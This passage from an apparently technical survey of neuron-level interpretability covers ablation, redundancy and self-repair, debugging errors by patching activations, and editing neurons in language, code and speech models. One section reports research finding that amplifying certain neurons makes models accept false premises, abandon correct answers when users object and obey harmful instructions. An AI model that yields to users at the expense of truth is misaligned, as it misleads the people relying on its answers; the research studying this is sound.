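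The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 answers with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 answers with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the exact split needs testing on new questions. He also identified the separate subsets from the margin, without checking the text the model would generate. The four small subsets whose text he did check, all for one question about *The Lion King*, were not separate, because they had two neurons in common.

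### Whether an explanation has to be unique

These results bear on the wider question of whether a behaviour has one correct explanation in terms of a model's parts. Yavuz discusses two studies that found several. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined small networks trained on toy tasks, where every candidate explanation can be listed. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen et al., 2026) found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. All were small and faithful, and in one of them no single connection was indispensable.

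In the min(4, a + b) example, neuron a and neuron b are each a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the pair is also complete. Some disagreements between explanations may therefore disappear when researchers look for every neuron that can contribute, instead of the smallest sufficient group. This won't settle cases where one circuit has two plausible interpretations.

A neuron group can be what Yavuz calls a useful handle on a model's behaviour even if other neurons could have produced the same change. Someone who only wants to change an answer mainly needs the edit to work reliably. When he patched the neurons on other two-step questions, using each question's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18% in the median case, compared with over 150% on the original questions. On rephrasings of the original questions, the subsets kept almost the same order of effectiveness. These groups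 therefore give control over particular questions, but little control over two-step reasoning in general.

The defense is weaker when the aim is to remove a behaviour. A researcher can push the margin below zero with one sufficiently strong group, but disabling an ability requires disabling every group that can provide it, including backups that were inactive before the ablation. Explanations also need to cover more than one group if the model normally uses several, because saying "the model uses these neurons" would then be misleading.

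### Testing for redundancy and compensation

Because a null result for one neuron is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, it is best to start with the whole shortlist:

1. Ablate all the candidates together, then each one separately. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the candidates are probably covering for one another.
2. With the group removed, rank the remaining neurons again and look for those whose scores have grown. These are possible backups.
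3. Test subsets in both directions, by removing them from the intact model and by keeping them while removing the rest of the group. All subsets of 12 neurons take 4,096 runs per input, but 20 neurons would take over a million, so larger groups call for random subsets of each size.
4. Remove the group again while holding the suspected backups at their values from the unedited run.

The last step gives an estimate of the compensation. If $m_{-G}$ is the margin after removing group $G$, and $m_{-G,\,C}$ is the margin when later neurons $C$ also keep their original values, then

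$$\text{compensation by } C = m_{-G} - m_{-G,\,C}.$$

In the first table, this is 4 − 4 = 0 for the redundant neurons and 4 − 0 = 4 for self-repair. For the neuron that subtracts 2.8, it is 0 − (−2.8) = 2.8. A negative result means $C$ normally passes on part of the group's signal, so restoring $C$ brings back some of what the ablation removed. It is better to hold only the suspected backups fixed, because holding every later neuron fixed would mix these two roles and make any neuron that works entirely through later ones look irrelevant.

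To remove the effect of normalization, a researcher can hold its divisors at their original values as well. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. It helps to report the original margin and the sizes of all sufficient subsets, as Yavuz suggests, so that readers can judge how much the finding depends on an uncertain answer.

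All these measurements come from decoder-only models, and the method needs some changes for translation. An encoder neuron affects the output logits only through the decoder's attention, so the formula for self-repair doesn't apply without modification. Holding activations fixed still works. For example, when Bau and colleagues zeroed a number neuron in the encoder's top layer, the translation of "parties" stayed plural. No later encoder layer could have compensated, but the decoder could have, for instance by attending more to another word. Repeating the edit with the attention weights held at their original values would test for that shift in attention.

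## Tracing an error to neurons and correcting it at run time

To debug a model, a researcher traces a wrong output back to the activations that produced it. A run-time correction then overwrites those activations each time the model runs, so the researcher can apply it to only some inputs.

### A debugging session in order

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". A session has six steps:

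1. Reproduce the error with random sampling turned off, find the first wrong token, and record the margin of the right token over the wrong one.
2. Find close inputs that succeed, such as "The keys to the cabinets". If no rewording works, a related model that gets the same input right can supply the contrast.
3. Rank neurons by how much they contribute to the difference in margin, then measure the best candidates directly.
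4. Read the texts that activate these candidates most, and look for a reason why they would matter here.
5. Intervene, starting with the value that each neuron takes on the succeeding input.
6. Test the same edit on errors that played no part in choosing the neurons, and on inputs that the model already got right.

The last step needs two counts, because a change in accuracy gives only the difference between outputs that the edit fixed and outputs that it broke. If the model's error rate is $e$, and the edit corrects a share $f$ of the errors and breaks a share $g$ of the right outputs, the new error rate is

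$$e' = e(1 - f) + (1 - e)\,g.$$

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and an edit corrects 60% of these errors, the error rate falls to 2%, provided the edit breaks no correct outputs. If it breaks more than about 3.2% of them, it adds more errors than it removes. This threshold is lower for rarer errors, so the edits that correct them have to be more specific.

### Cause, symptom or unrelated push

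An edit that corrects an output may have restored the activation that went wrong. It may instead have blocked a later consequence of the fault, or pushed the output in the right direction for an unrelated reason. A small invented model shows how to distinguish these outcomes. Neuron P tracks the subject's number and is normally 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A later neuron R supports "is" and equals max(0, 0.5 − P). Neuron Q, like neuron C in the first section, is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The margin of "are" over "is" is

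$$m = P - 2R + 5Q.$$

For "The keys to the cabinets", P is 1, R is 0 and the margin is 1. In the failing sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", the singular noun lowers P to 0.1, so R is 0.4 and the margin is −0.7. For "The key to the cabinets", P is −1, R is 1.5 and the margin is −4, which correctly favors "is".

| Edit | Margin in the failing sentence | Margin in the working plural sentence, with the neuron at its failing value | Margin in the singular sentence after the same edit |
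|---|---|---|---|
| P set to 1 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| R set to 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Q set to 1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three edits correct the failing sentence, and the irrelevant neuron Q has the largest effect. Copying values from the failing sentence into the working one is more informative. P's value reproduces the error, R's reproduces only part of it, and Q's reproduces none of it because Q is 0 in both sentences.

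In a different model, a later neuron like R might reproduce the whole error. The researcher can then correct each neuron in turn and check which other activations return to normal. Setting P to 1 brings R back to 0, but P stays at 0.1 when R is set to 0.

The cause of an error isn't always the best place to correct it. Setting P to 1 makes the singular sentence wrong, so the researcher has to know which subjects are plural, whereas zeroing R leaves the singular sentence right.

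### Correcting agreement in an LSTM

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) traced errors of this kind in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 neurons and no encoder. The test set has 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, which keep the grammar but replace the content words at random. In each sentence, at least three tokens separate the subject from its verb. The model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 78.1% of the natural sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

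To find out when the error arises, they trained probes to predict the verb's number from the activations at each word. In the second layer's memory cell, the probes were 91% accurate on sentences that the model got right and 65% accurate on sentences that it got wrong. The gap was already present at the subject and the next word, before any distracting noun had appeared. After a distracting noun, the probes did worse than chance on the sentences the model got wrong.

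The researchers therefore intervened at the subject, using the probes in reverse. Once the model had processed the subject, they compared each probe's prediction with the correct number and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error $L$:

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

For a logistic probe with weights $w$ and the usual loss, this adds $0.5\,(y - p)\,w$ to the activations, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a plural and $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. If the subject is plural, the step is $0.3w$ when $p$ is 0.4 and $0.025w$ when $p$ is 0.95. The edit is large where the subject's grammatical number is unclear and small where the model already represents it well. It applies to the hidden vector and memory cell of both layers, so it can change up to 2,600 values at once, moving them along directions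 in activation space rather than editing a few neurons.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. There are only 41 natural sentences, so the seven-point gain is a rise from 32 right answers to 35. The 369 nonsense variants add a net 18 right answers, but they repeat the structures of the same 41 sentences.

For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". The edit lowered the score of "suggest" by 0.74 and raised that of "suggests" by 0.06, while the scores of the words in between hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues also found no strong change in how well the model predicted a small corpus of other sentences.

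There is good evidence that the edit acted on the cause. Probes at later words also became more accurate, including those on the gates, which the researchers had not edited. This resembles R returning to normal after the edit to P. Two further tests would be to give the edit the wrong number, which should push accuracy well below 78%, and to take equally large steps in random directions, which should have little effect.

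However, the method needs the correct number for every sentence. It tests a diagnosis well, but it could correct errors in practice only if another program, such as a parser, supplied the number.

### Descriptions of what activates a neuron

Reading the texts that activate a neuron takes time, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce produced descriptions of all of them for about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

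The method first collects the excerpts of web text and chat logs on which a neuron's activation is highest, and separately those on which it is most negative. A language model called the explainer receives 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating words marked, and proposes 25 descriptions. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new excerpts, 20 that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The method selects the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

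The scoring can correct a misleading first impression of a neuron. The excerpts for one neuron in the last layer included a notice to shareholders, a Russian passage about data sets and an Italian sentence about black holes. The proposal "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, so the neuron seems to respond to letters rather than a topic.

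The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. A correlation of 0.61 means that a linear fit explains about 37% of the variance, so a typical description leaves much of a neuron's activity unexplained.

Transluce also built Monitor, an interface that lets a user search and group neurons by their descriptions and edit whole groups. One of its test cases is the question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, which language models have often got wrong. As dates or Bible verses, 9.11 comes after 9.8, so neurons for dates or verses, which a user can find by their descriptions, could plausibly push a model towards the wrong answer.

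Getting the right answer after switching off such a group would not be enough to confirm this explanation, because the question has only two possible answers and any disturbance to a close decision has a good chance of producing the right one. If the explanation is correct, the same edit should also help with 7.9 and 7.12, where the decimal order and the verse order disagree, but make little difference to 7.2 and 7.5, where they agree. Swapping the order of the two numbers in the question would show whether the edit merely makes the model choose whichever comes first. The edited model should also still place verse 9:11 after verse 9:8. Otherwise, the edit has removed something useful.

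A high score doesn't guarantee that a description will support such an edit. Choi and colleagues found that behaviours sometimes depend on activations below the highest range, which their descriptions may not cover. The score also measures only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that plausible descriptions can fail causal tests. For instance, a neuron that is active on years in the 1990s might mainly make a closing bracket more likely, because such years often appear in brackets. The description would predict the neuron's activations well, but editing the neuron wouldn't change which decade the model writes about.

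A causal test checks whether the description predicts the effect of an edit. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues on the capital of the state containing Dallas, the descriptions predicted the effect for five of the six groups of neurons. For the neuron in the invented example, a researcher could patch in its value from a sentence about the 1850s. If the neuron represents the decade, the date the model writes should change; otherwise, only the bracket's probability should change.

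Later work has tried to make the descriptions more detailed. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that one description is too vague for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Their method splits a broad first description into separate conditions and groups the similar conditions. It then repeatedly rewrites each group's description, using the description's score as feedback.

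In the layers tested, the method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers depend partly on how the method groups the conditions, so they don't prove that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer. But Liu and colleagues also score descriptions by how well they correlate with activations, so a higher score still doesn't show what an edit will do.

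### Answers in the wrong language

Llama3-8B, a decoder-only model, often replies in English to questions in other languages. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, applied most of the debugging steps to this error. Across 14 non-English languages, an average of only 35.7% of the lines in the model's answers were in the right language.

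They first located the token at which each answer switched language. They then compared the model with a version trained further on multilingual conversations, which rarely makes this mistake. When they replaced only the first wrong token with the one this version chose and let the original model continue, the share of lines in the right language rose from 39.9% to 73.3% (averages include English). Much of the error therefore depends on a single generation step, which makes it much easier to choose where to look for neurons.

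At that step, they converted the residual stream after each layer into word predictions. English words dominated the middle layers whether or not the answer ended up in the right language. In the last few layers, words in the intended language overtook English when the model succeeded but not when it failed.

They scored each feed-forward neuron by how much its output directly raised the log-probability of a token $w$, here the one at which the language switched:

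$$\text{score}_i = \log p(w \mid r + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid r).$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream before the neuron's layer adds its output, and $a_i v_i$ is the neuron's contribution. The researchers tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons from these scores, and set the chosen neurons to zero while the model generated its answer. The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language.

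| Neurons set to zero | Average | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.0 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| Most often among a prompt's top 300 | 35.8 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Highest total score | 67.1 | 80.6 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| Largest drop in score after multilingual training | 77.8 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 50.0 | 40.3 |

Zeroing the neurons that most often reached the top 300 had almost no effect on the average, so the improvement from the other two lists doesn't come simply from disabling any 100 high-scoring neurons.

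Nie and colleagues say the edit matches multilingual training for most languages, but their figures don't support this. The multilingually trained model produces at least 93.8% of its lines in the right language for each of the 14 languages, and the edited model comes within five points of it only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian.

The edit generalized to new prompts. With neurons chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, the share of lines in the right language rose from 39.9% to 74.3%. The edit slightly reduced accuracy on other tasks, from 98.4% to 98.2% on sentiment classification and from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among XNLI's three possible answers would give about 33%, so the model lost more than a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The comparison of neuron lists leaves out English, where the unedited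 model was already almost always right, so users who write in English are an important group for further testing.

It is unclear whether the edit removed the cause of the error. The score selects neurons that directly promote the unwanted token, so zeroing them should make that token less likely even if the original fault was a missing signal for the intended language. The drop in score after multilingual training is some evidence that these neurons caused the error, but a neuron's score can also fall because its input from earlier layers has changed.

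Patching between the two versions would be a stronger test, since their neurons correspond. If the 100 neurons cause the fault, copying their values from the original model into the multilingual version should restore the English answers. If it doesn't, zeroing them probably suppresses an effect of the fault rather than its cause.

A related experiment suggests that strengthening the target language and suppressing the unwanted one both help. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question. Adding to the activations of the target language's neurons worked 43.3% of the time, and also zeroing the neurons for the question's language raised this to the 55.4% mentioned earlier. But related languages share many neurons. Swedish and Danish share 290, about three quarters of each language's set, so strengthening one could easily produce the other.

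### Neurons that predict false answers

Language models often hallucinate, which means that they give plausible answers that are false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict this in six decoder-only models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For every neuron, they measured the size of its output relative to the output of its whole layer,

$$c_i = \frac{\lVert a_i v_i \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{FF}(x) \rVert},$$

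at the tokens that contain the answer. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to trivia questions, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left only about nine neurons.

On trivia questions, these small groups predicted false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for equally many random neurons. In five of the six models, they also worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on these questions was 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

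To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text in the prompt, give up a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect a tendency to comply with the user at the expense of the truth. The average slope of compliance against the factor was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, switching the neurons off reduces compliance by only about three points.

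A model that complies less doesn't necessarily give more accurate answers to ordinary questions. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two related models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They generated ten answers to each question, trained the probe only on questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, and then edited the selected neurons on held-out questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

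| Model and questions | No edit | Neurons set to zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy in both models, although it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused false answers. Cavus and colleagues take these statistically significant changes as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect. The changes do support some effect, but it is small and the opposite of what a correction needs. In Gemma, setting random neurons to zero also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so only one point of the 2.4-point loss is specific to the chosen neurons.

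The scoring counts a refusal to answer as wrong, which may have hidden a benefit. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 false answers to 100 questions, and an edit changes this to 47 right, 33 false and 20 refusals. Accuracy falls by three points even though false answers fall by about a third. We would expect more refusals if the neurons make a model comply, so right answers, false answers and refusals should be counted separately.

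The choice of neurons may also have mattered. Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues selected only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight contributes more to true answers than to false ones, so removing it could do harm.

Redundancy may also explain the small effect. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. The penalty tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group, more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers switched to a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed at the top of the ranking. Zeroing a selected neuron together with the neurons closely correlated with it would test whether those neurons had been compensating for its loss.

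There is better evidence for using these neurons to warn of false answers. A probe trained on Gemma's answers to trivia questions also worked on biomedical questions, where it scored a false answer higher than a true one about 87% of the time.

When errors are rare, even a good probe can flag more true answers than false ones. Suppose 10% of answers are false, and the probe flags 80% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones. Only 31% of the flagged answers are false, so a system that withheld all of them would withhold more than two true answers for every false one.

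### Neurons that help or hinder a task

Some neurons may make a model less likely to answer correctly across a whole task, and a researcher can look for them without knowing the right answer to each new question. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in the decoder-only models LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2. The four tasks were recognizing names, finding phrases, classifying sentiment and answering commonsense questions, all as multiple-choice questions with four options.

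They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the right option compared with the other three. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, they added up the scores from three versions of every question, each with the options in a different order. They excluded neurons that ranked among the most helpful on some questions and among the most harmful on others. Five questions per task were enough to choose the neurons, and they tested on 100 others.

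The intervention doubled helpful neurons, zeroed harmful ones, or did both, with a limit of 100 neurons. The table shows the average improvement in accuracy relative to the unedited model, so a rise from 60% to 70% would be a 16.7% improvement.

| Model | Helpful neurons doubled | Harmful neurons zeroed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% |
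| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |

Intervening on random neurons improved accuracy by less than 1%. The gains from zeroing are more interesting for debugging because they suggest that the zeroed neurons normally reduce accuracy.

The reported gains for the combined edit are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers varied the mix of helpful and harmful neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best result. They did the same for the methods they compared it with. Choosing the mix on separate questions would give a fairer estimate.

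They also counted how many questions the model got right in at least two of the three versions. This is stricter, since a model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting each version right but only a 15.6% chance of getting at least two right. By this measure, the combined edit improved LLaMA 2 7B by 31.0% but LLaMA 2 13B by only 7.1%.

Zeroing a neuron can improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the task. If a model chooses option A too often, a neuron that supports A will lower accuracy overall once the order of the options varies. Zeroing it would then raise accuracy on sentiment questions without making the model better at judging sentiment. A researcher can check for this by counting how often the model chooses each letter before and after the edit, and by asking for the answer in words without listing options. If the improvement disappears without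 the letters, the edit has only corrected a bias in which letters the model chooses.

A neuron that helps with one task can hinder another, so this kind of edit has to be switched on or off depending on the task. But Li, Pang and colleagues found that strengthening the neurons for one task sometimes improved performance on others.

### Finding the faulty side of an encoder-decoder

The corrections above all come from models without an encoder. Bau and colleagues edited tense and gender in an encoder-decoder, but the translations they changed were not necessarily wrong. Calm-Whisper is a method for reducing hallucinations in Whisper, an encoder-decoder for speech recognition, but it works on attention heads rather than single neurons.

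The six debugging steps still apply to encoder-decoders, but it helps to find out first whether the error comes from the encoder's states or the decoder. Suppose a summary names a person who doesn't appear in the article. The researcher can keep the summary unchanged up to that name and measure how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The researcher then runs the decoder again on the same partial summary, but with the encoder states from a slightly reworded article that the model summarises correctly.

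If the right name now ranks higher, the difference between the two sets of encoder states is enough to produce the error, and the search can continue among the encoder's neurons. If the wrong name still ranks higher, the text the decoder has already generated may be causing the error. The name probably comes from what the decoder learned in training about how such sentences continue if the decoder still produces it when given the encoder states of an unrelated article.

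Replacing the whole set of states works even if the two articles differ in length, because attention can handle any number of positions. Patching single encoder neurons is harder because each position in one article needs a counterpart in the other. This is much easier when the reworded article has the same number of tokens as the original.

When a speech recognition model invents words during silence, there is no correct word to compare them with. The researcher can instead use the margin of the end-of-text token over the first invented word, and take the contrast from a similar silent recording on which the model stops immediately.

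The token replacement that Nie and colleagues used also applies directly here. If replacing the first wrong word with the right one repairs the rest of the output, a decoder edit needs to run only at that step. If the output goes wrong again a few words later, the fault is still present, and the edit has to keep running or move to the encoder.

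## Making a correction permanent

A run-time correction needs extra code whenever the model runs, but some corrections can be reproduced exactly by changing the model's weights. Anyone who runs the edited model then gets the corrected behaviour without that code, but the change applies to every input until someone restores the old weights.

### From activations to weights

A feed-forward part outputs $\sum_i a_i v_i + b$, where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation, $v_i$ is its output vector and $b$ is the bias. Zeroing neuron $i$ at every token removes the term $a_i v_i$ from every sum, as does setting $v_i$ to zero. Multiplying the activation by $s$ is the same as replacing $v_i$ with $s v_i$. Adding a constant $c$ to the activation adds $c v_i$ to every output, so a researcher can add $c v_i$ to the bias instead. To clamp the neuron at $c$, the researcher sets $v_i$ to zero and adds $c$ times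 the old $v_i$ to the bias.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with $v_1 = (2, 1)$ and $v_2 = (0, 3)$, and the bias is $(1, 0)$. Their activations are 3 and 1 at the first token, and 1 and 2 at the second.

| Edit to neuron 1 at every token | Equivalent weights | Output at token 1 | Output at token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (7, 6) | (3, 7) |
| Set to 0 | $v_1$ = (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 6) |
| Doubled | $v_1$ = (4, 2) | (13, 9) | (5, 8) |
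| Raised by 0.5 | $b$ = (2, 0.5) | (8, 6.5) | (4, 7.5) |
| Clamped at 2 | $v_1$ = (0, 0), $b$ = (5, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 8) |

Zeroing neuron 1 at the first token only should give (1, 3) and (3, 7). For that, $v_1$ would have to be (0, 0) at the first token and (2, 1) at the second, but the model uses the same $v_1$ at every token. The tense edit by Bau and colleagues has this problem because it sets a value only at chosen source verbs. Their ablations do not, because they zero coordinates of the finished encoder states at every word, which is the same as zeroing the weights through which the decoder reads those coordinates.

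A stored edit can still depend on the input in a limited way. If $V$ is the matrix of output vectors and the edit replaces the activations $a$ with $Ma + c$, then

$$V(Ma + c) + b = (VM)\,a + (Vc + b),$$

so new weights $VM$ and a new bias $Vc + b$ reproduce it exactly. *WAQS* (2026) applies this principle to steering, using a probe whose gradient is a linear function of the activations plus a constant. The agreement correction by Giulianelli and colleagues doesn't qualify. Its step size depends on a probability, which is not linear in the activations, and on the right answer, which has to come from outside the model.

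A bias can store a constant offset. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but this is true only of the weight matrices. In a model without biases, such as Llama, the researcher has to add one. In a gated layer, this works only for a shift in the neuron's full activation, because a shift in the gate's output is multiplied by a second number that changes from token to token.

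### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They studied BERT-base, an encoder-only model with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons. Their search has four steps:

1. Phrase the fact in several ways with the answer left blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".
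2. For each phrasing, score the neurons at the blank with integrated gradients, raising the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and using the probability of the right answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only those that pass step 3 in more than 70% of the phrasings, which should remove neurons that respond to particular wording.

They adjusted the 70% threshold separately for each kind of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The result of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore partly reflects the method, and is weak evidence that BERT stores each fact in so few neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09.

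Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. But a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.50 only to about 0.36, so the right answer will often still be the most probable.

To replace a fact permanently, Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors of about four neurons:

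$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'.$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers, so whenever the neuron is active, it now pushes the model towards the new word. The edit left out neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts of the same kind. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. The same change to random neurons never produced the new answer. But random neurons are a weak control here too, because most are nearly inactive on any given prompt.

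They also tried to erase entire categories of facts by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result with perplexity, which is 100 if the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 100.

| Facts erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase for other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
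| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The erasure looks fairly specific, but there was little to erase for birthplaces and occupations, since BERT typically gave the right answer a probability below 0.1% before the erasure. Citizenship, which BERT predicted best, was also the hardest to erase.

### Repairing code models one neuron at a time

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, developed a method called MINT for decoder-only models that write code. It needs one example of the error and works through the output token by token:

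1. When the model's top token is wrong, estimate from activations and gradients which neurons contributed most to it, and keep ten candidates.
2. Subtract the vector that represents the wrong token in the model's last layer from the one that represents the right token, and normalize the difference to get a direction $s$.
3. For each candidate with weights $r$, compute the patch $r' = (r + \alpha s)/(1 + \alpha)$, with the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the right token as probable as possible.
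4. Try out the patches and apply the one that does most to close the gap in probability between the two tokens.
5. If the wrong token is still on top, patch another neuron, up to a limit of five. If that fails too, restore the old weights.

Step 4 matters because the neurons that contribute most to an error are not always the ones that can correct it. On average, MINT changed 1.00 neurons per corrected error and took 12 to 32 seconds on one GPU. In StarCoder2-3B, the share of correct tokens rose from 81.0% to 93.5% for lines of Python and from 61.9% to 86.1% for shell commands.

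These percentages overstate what a user would gain. Gu and colleagues scored each repair on the same example it was meant to fix, and started each example with a fresh copy of the model. The figures show that MINT can usually make a model produce a given answer, but not that the repaired model writes better code.

To measure side effects, they built a benchmark of 450 samples in 15 groups, covering operators, keywords and function names. After each repair, they tested the model on nine related samples from the same group and on 14 samples from the other groups. The table gives the change in accuracy, which should be large for related samples and near zero for unrelated ones.

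| Model | Related samples | Unrelated samples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 67.5 points | 15.6 points |
| StarCoder2-3B | 47.6 points | 5.8 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | 27.3 points | 5.3 points |

The benchmark's criterion for what should carry over is questionable. Each group has one token that the model currently prefers, such as "for", and three others that take turns as the required answer, such as "while". A repair that replaces "for" with "while" in one sample scores higher if it does the same in the nine related samples. In real code, many of the other loops would have been right as they were, and changing them too would create new errors.

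### Removing memorised addresses

Language models sometimes memorise private details from their training text. Belinkov's talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* describes how to remove such details by editing selected neurons. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) presents one such method and tests it on two decoder-only models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-J.

REVS targets the two rarest tokens of an email address, since nobody can reconstruct the address without them. It finds the layers whose output promotes a target token. Among the 1,000 most active neurons in such a layer, it picks those whose output vectors favour the token most. If $U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every word, the edit to an output vector $v$ is

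$$q = Uv, \qquad q_t \leftarrow \text{a low score}, \qquad v \leftarrow U^{+} q,$$

where $t$ is the target token and $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. Because it is only approximate, the method repeats the edit until the token ranks low enough. Zeroing $v$ would remove everything the neuron contributes, whereas this edit is meant to change the score of one token.

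Ashuach and colleagues measured removal by the rank of the harder of the two tokens, where 100 means the token is no longer in the model's top 100 predictions. They also counted how many other memorised items of the same kind the model could still reproduce. The table compares REVS in Llama-3-8B with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move.

| Items removed | Removal, REVS | Removal, fine-tuning | Other items kept, REVS | Other items kept, fine-tuning |
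|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 53.0 | 65.7% | 49.3% |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 59.1 | 30.9% | 18.6% |
| Invented social security numbers | 98.9 | 63.9 | 82.2% | 24.3% |

REVS did better on every measure in the table, but removing 50 email addresses also erased about a third of the others the model had memorised. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 62.2 to 61.8, so a general test can miss damage to closely related material.

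The number of "selected neurons" can also be large. For email addresses, the limit was 45 per layer. If that limit applies to each token separately, as in the published algorithm, 50 addresses with two tokens each could change up to 4,500 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.

### Where a fact appears and where to edit it

All these methods first locate a behaviour and then edit that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first step helps the second. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing, which restores a few layers at a time after noise has hidden the subject, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which edits the output projection of one feed-forward layer. ROME can change the output vectors of all the neurons in that layer, so it edits a layer rather than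 individual neurons.

Edits generally did not work better in the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

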